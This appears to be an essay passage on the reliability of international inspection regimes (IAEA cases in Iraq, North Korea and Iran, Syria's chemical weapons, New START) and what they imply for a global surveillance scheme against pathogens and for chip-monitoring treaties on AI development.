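Imitation has the opposite effect. Suppose each departure gives every remaining member a 0.25 percent chance of leaving too. The first departure would then lead to about one more on average. At 1 percent, the first departure would directly prompt about two more, each of which could prompt others, and the chance that most members eventually left would be about three in four. States also wouldn't decide independently in practice, because a war or a scandal over misuse of the system could give dozens of governments the same reason to leave.

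A departure does less harm if the other members can reverse it quickly. If each state had a 0.1 percent chance of leaving each year and stayed out for one year on average, all states would be inside the scheme at once about 83 percent of the time. If absences averaged ten years, that would fall to 15 percent.

### What inspectors found and missed

Most states have promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check these states' nuclear material. In the 1980s the inspectors visited Iraq about twice a year and found nothing wrong, but they could inspect only the facilities it had declared. Iraqi scientists were secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, some at the same site the inspectors visited.

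Foreign intelligence services missed most of this work too. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to let them search the country. Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads when they chased trucks carrying enrichment equipment, but the inspectors photographed the trucks and later dismantled the program. The IAEA then drew up an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though states may decline to sign it.

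In early 2003 inspectors reported finding no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States invaded anyway, and the inspectors turned out to be right. A dominant power that enforces a ban can therefore go to war over its own false positive.

Inspectors caught North Korea early, when they analyzed samples in 1992 and found that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea threatened to leave the NPT, froze its program under a 1994 deal with the United States, then expelled the inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal the next month. It tested a bomb in 2006, and years of UN sanctions have not made it disarm.

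Under threat of attack, Syria let inspectors verify the destruction of much of its chemical arsenal, but not all of it. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals, and inspectors verified their destruction. But the government had hidden part of its program and used sarin again in 2017. When international investigators blamed the government, Russia ended their mandate with a veto at the UN Security Council. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in 2024, inspectors estimated that more than 100 sites might have been part of the program, several times as many as Assad had declared.

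The treaty that bans biological weapons is the most relevant one for pathogens, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people.

### Iran since 2015

In 2015 Iran accepted unusually close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to it, and Iran later cut back inspectors' access. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the attack.

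The strikes set Iran's program back by destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but they also left the outside world knowing less about its most dangerous material. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the strikes. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) reports that the IAEA can't verify the status of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors would normally check such material every month. They also don't know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they had planned to visit on the day the strikes began.

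Diplomacy has not yet restored inspectors' access in Iran. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum, and IAEA head Rafael Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). But Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

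In September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, 15 months after finding it in breach. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers council action unlikely because Russia and China opposed the decision and both have vetoes. The council imposed several rounds of sanctions after a similar referral in 2006. At a council meeting in October, Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). As of mid-November, the IAEA had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026)). It still could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of a weapons program (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’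 towards inspections*).

Iran replies that nobody can expect inspections while the US president is threatening to attack again. Its ambassador told the board that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster Press TV. Iran also worries about leaks because the United States recently offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program.

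Such worries have a precedent. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. A preventive surveillance regime would make this problem much worse, because cameras that could film someone making a pathogen could also film generals and show where they slept. Structured transparency might reassure a government that foreigners would see only the alerts, but the government would have to trust the software to keep everything else hidden during a war.

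Iran remains in the NPT. In September, members of parliament introduced a bill to leave it (John, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2026), and in November a senior member called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV, *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). But another member said that higher officials had ruled it out and that even debating it could do Iran further harm (Vetogate, *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية*, 2026). He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. So penalties seem to discourage formal withdrawal, but a state can stay in a treaty and still keep inspectors out.

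The NPT's history shows the same thing. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal in roughly 9,000 combined years of membership since 1970, a rate of about 0.01 percent a year, as in the middle row of the table. But the IAEA's board has found six states in breach of their inspection agreements (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), and that count includes only detected breaches. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built nuclear weapons. If those three stayed out of a surveillance scheme, a fifth of humanity would be unmonitored.

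The NPT also requires far less of its members than a global surveillance scheme would. Most governments never wanted nuclear weapons, and letting inspectors into a few nuclear plants is a small burden for them. Under a surveillance scheme, every government would have to weigh the drawbacks of filming its own citizens.

### A treaty that nobody broke in secret

A monitoring agreement can also end without anyone hiding anything. Under New START, a 2010 treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year to check missiles and count warheads. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades.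 *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

After those six months, the two governments were still not talking, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. In November the leaders of all three countries agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, though experts expected no major breakthrough (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026)).

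The inspections had worked well for nine years, and the treaty failed without either side catching the other with hidden warheads. It failed because relations got worse and it had an expiry date. If a surveillance treaty expired every 20 years to protect against entrenchment, its members would need to be on reasonable terms at each renewal.

### Watching chips instead of people

Some researchers want to use similar inspections to control AI development. These inspections would look for dangerous AI, so they would not find someone making a pathogen at home, but keeping states in the scheme would be difficult in the same way.

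*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would move the vast majority of AI chips into declared facilities. Inspectors could then check how operators use the chips, or confirm that the chips are switched off. According to the draft, large data centers would be easy to deal with because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. Each government would collect the chips from smaller data centers in its own country, while an international body coordinated oversight. The draft also notes that arms control treaties often forbid members to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of checking compliance.

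*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how the inspections might work. Guards from several countries could watch the gates of a data center to stop anyone from smuggling chips in or out, and inspectors could install their own cameras to make sure nobody removed or modified the chips inside. The paper rates joint monitoring of the gates as highly feasible within two years. The precedent it gives is START, an earlier US-Russian treaty under which American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what came out. Some other methods would be difficult in a data center that mixed old chips with new ones.

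Chips are easier to monitor than people. A few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, large data centers use enormous amounts of power, and inspectors can count chips without looking into anyone's private life. Training a large AI model also takes weeks or months, so a government that discovered a violation might have time to respond, whereas someone with a finished pathogen could release it in a minute.

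But cameras and gates can only detect a violation, and other governments still have to act on it. The draft treaty relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, which could put heavy pressure on almost any other country. The coalition would be much weaker if either of the two cheated or protected an ally that did. The leading powers are on opposite sides over Iran, even though they have all promised to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

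### Too weak or too strong

An international body that can only inspect and complain will leave gaps. To close them within days, it would need the power to override any government, and few outsiders could then correct the body itself.

In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that one of the main dangers of a world government is that people could not leave it. Somin thinks people choose a government more effectively by moving than by voting, because a move changes their own lives, while a single vote almost never decides an election. If a world government became oppressive, people would have nowhere else to go, so it would not need a wall like East Germany's to keep them in. Somin also warns that powerful global institutions could become a world government in practice, and might meet less opposition than an openly declared one.

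Under a treaty among independent states, people could still leave a bad government, but they would be monitored wherever they went. A dissident who fled abroad might live under fairer courts and better keyholders. But if the countries shared alerts, the old government could accuse the dissident of making pathogens and ask the new government to search for the dissident.

To illustrate how risks add up, Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. Over a century, the risk would be 63 percent. The essay gives it as 37 percent, which is the chance of avoiding dictatorship.

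The risk with a weak body is that states leave and somebody in one of them causes a catastrophe. In the scheme where each state has a 0.1 percent chance of leaving each year and stays out for a year on average, suppose each year a state spends outside carries a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe. The world's risk is then about 0.4 percent a year, or 32 percent over a century, which is half the risk of dictatorship in Somin's example. But if states stayed out for ten years on average, the risk over a century would be about 98 percent. Absences that long are possible, since North Korea has been out of the NPT for more than 23 years. The choice between a weak body and a strong one therefore depends heavily on how quickly the weak one can bring a state back.

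Somin would rather rely on cooperation among a few major powers. That can work for climate change, because a handful of countries produce most greenhouse gases and the rest can't undo the benefit. It isn't enough for a pathogen, which could come from the smallest country. But the major powers could agree among themselves and then press everyone else to join. The NPT began much this way, with a text that the United States and the Soviet Union worked out together. The powers would still watch each other, so the scheme would keep some outside checks, but small countries would have little protection if the large ones agreed to abuse it.

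In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney describes unions that fall between a loose treaty and a world state. Their members restrain each other so that neither the center nor any one member can dominate. The main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up separate foreign policies but kept their own militias, and the federal army was tiny.

In a surveillance scheme on this model, each country might control its own sensors, recordings and police. Foreign testers would stage mock attacks to check that the monitoring worked, and foreign keyholders could block improper searches. Because no central agency would have the recordings or an army, anyone trying to capture the whole system would have to do it country by country. If a country failed its tests, the others would jointly cut off its trade and travel until it passed.

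Deudney's example also shows how such a union can break. When eleven southern states seceded in 1860 and 1861 to protect slavery, the others had to let them go or fight. They fought, and the war left the federal government much stronger than the founders had designed it to be. A surveillance union would face the same choice the first time a member left, and if the weapon was a cheap pathogen, it might have only days to decide.
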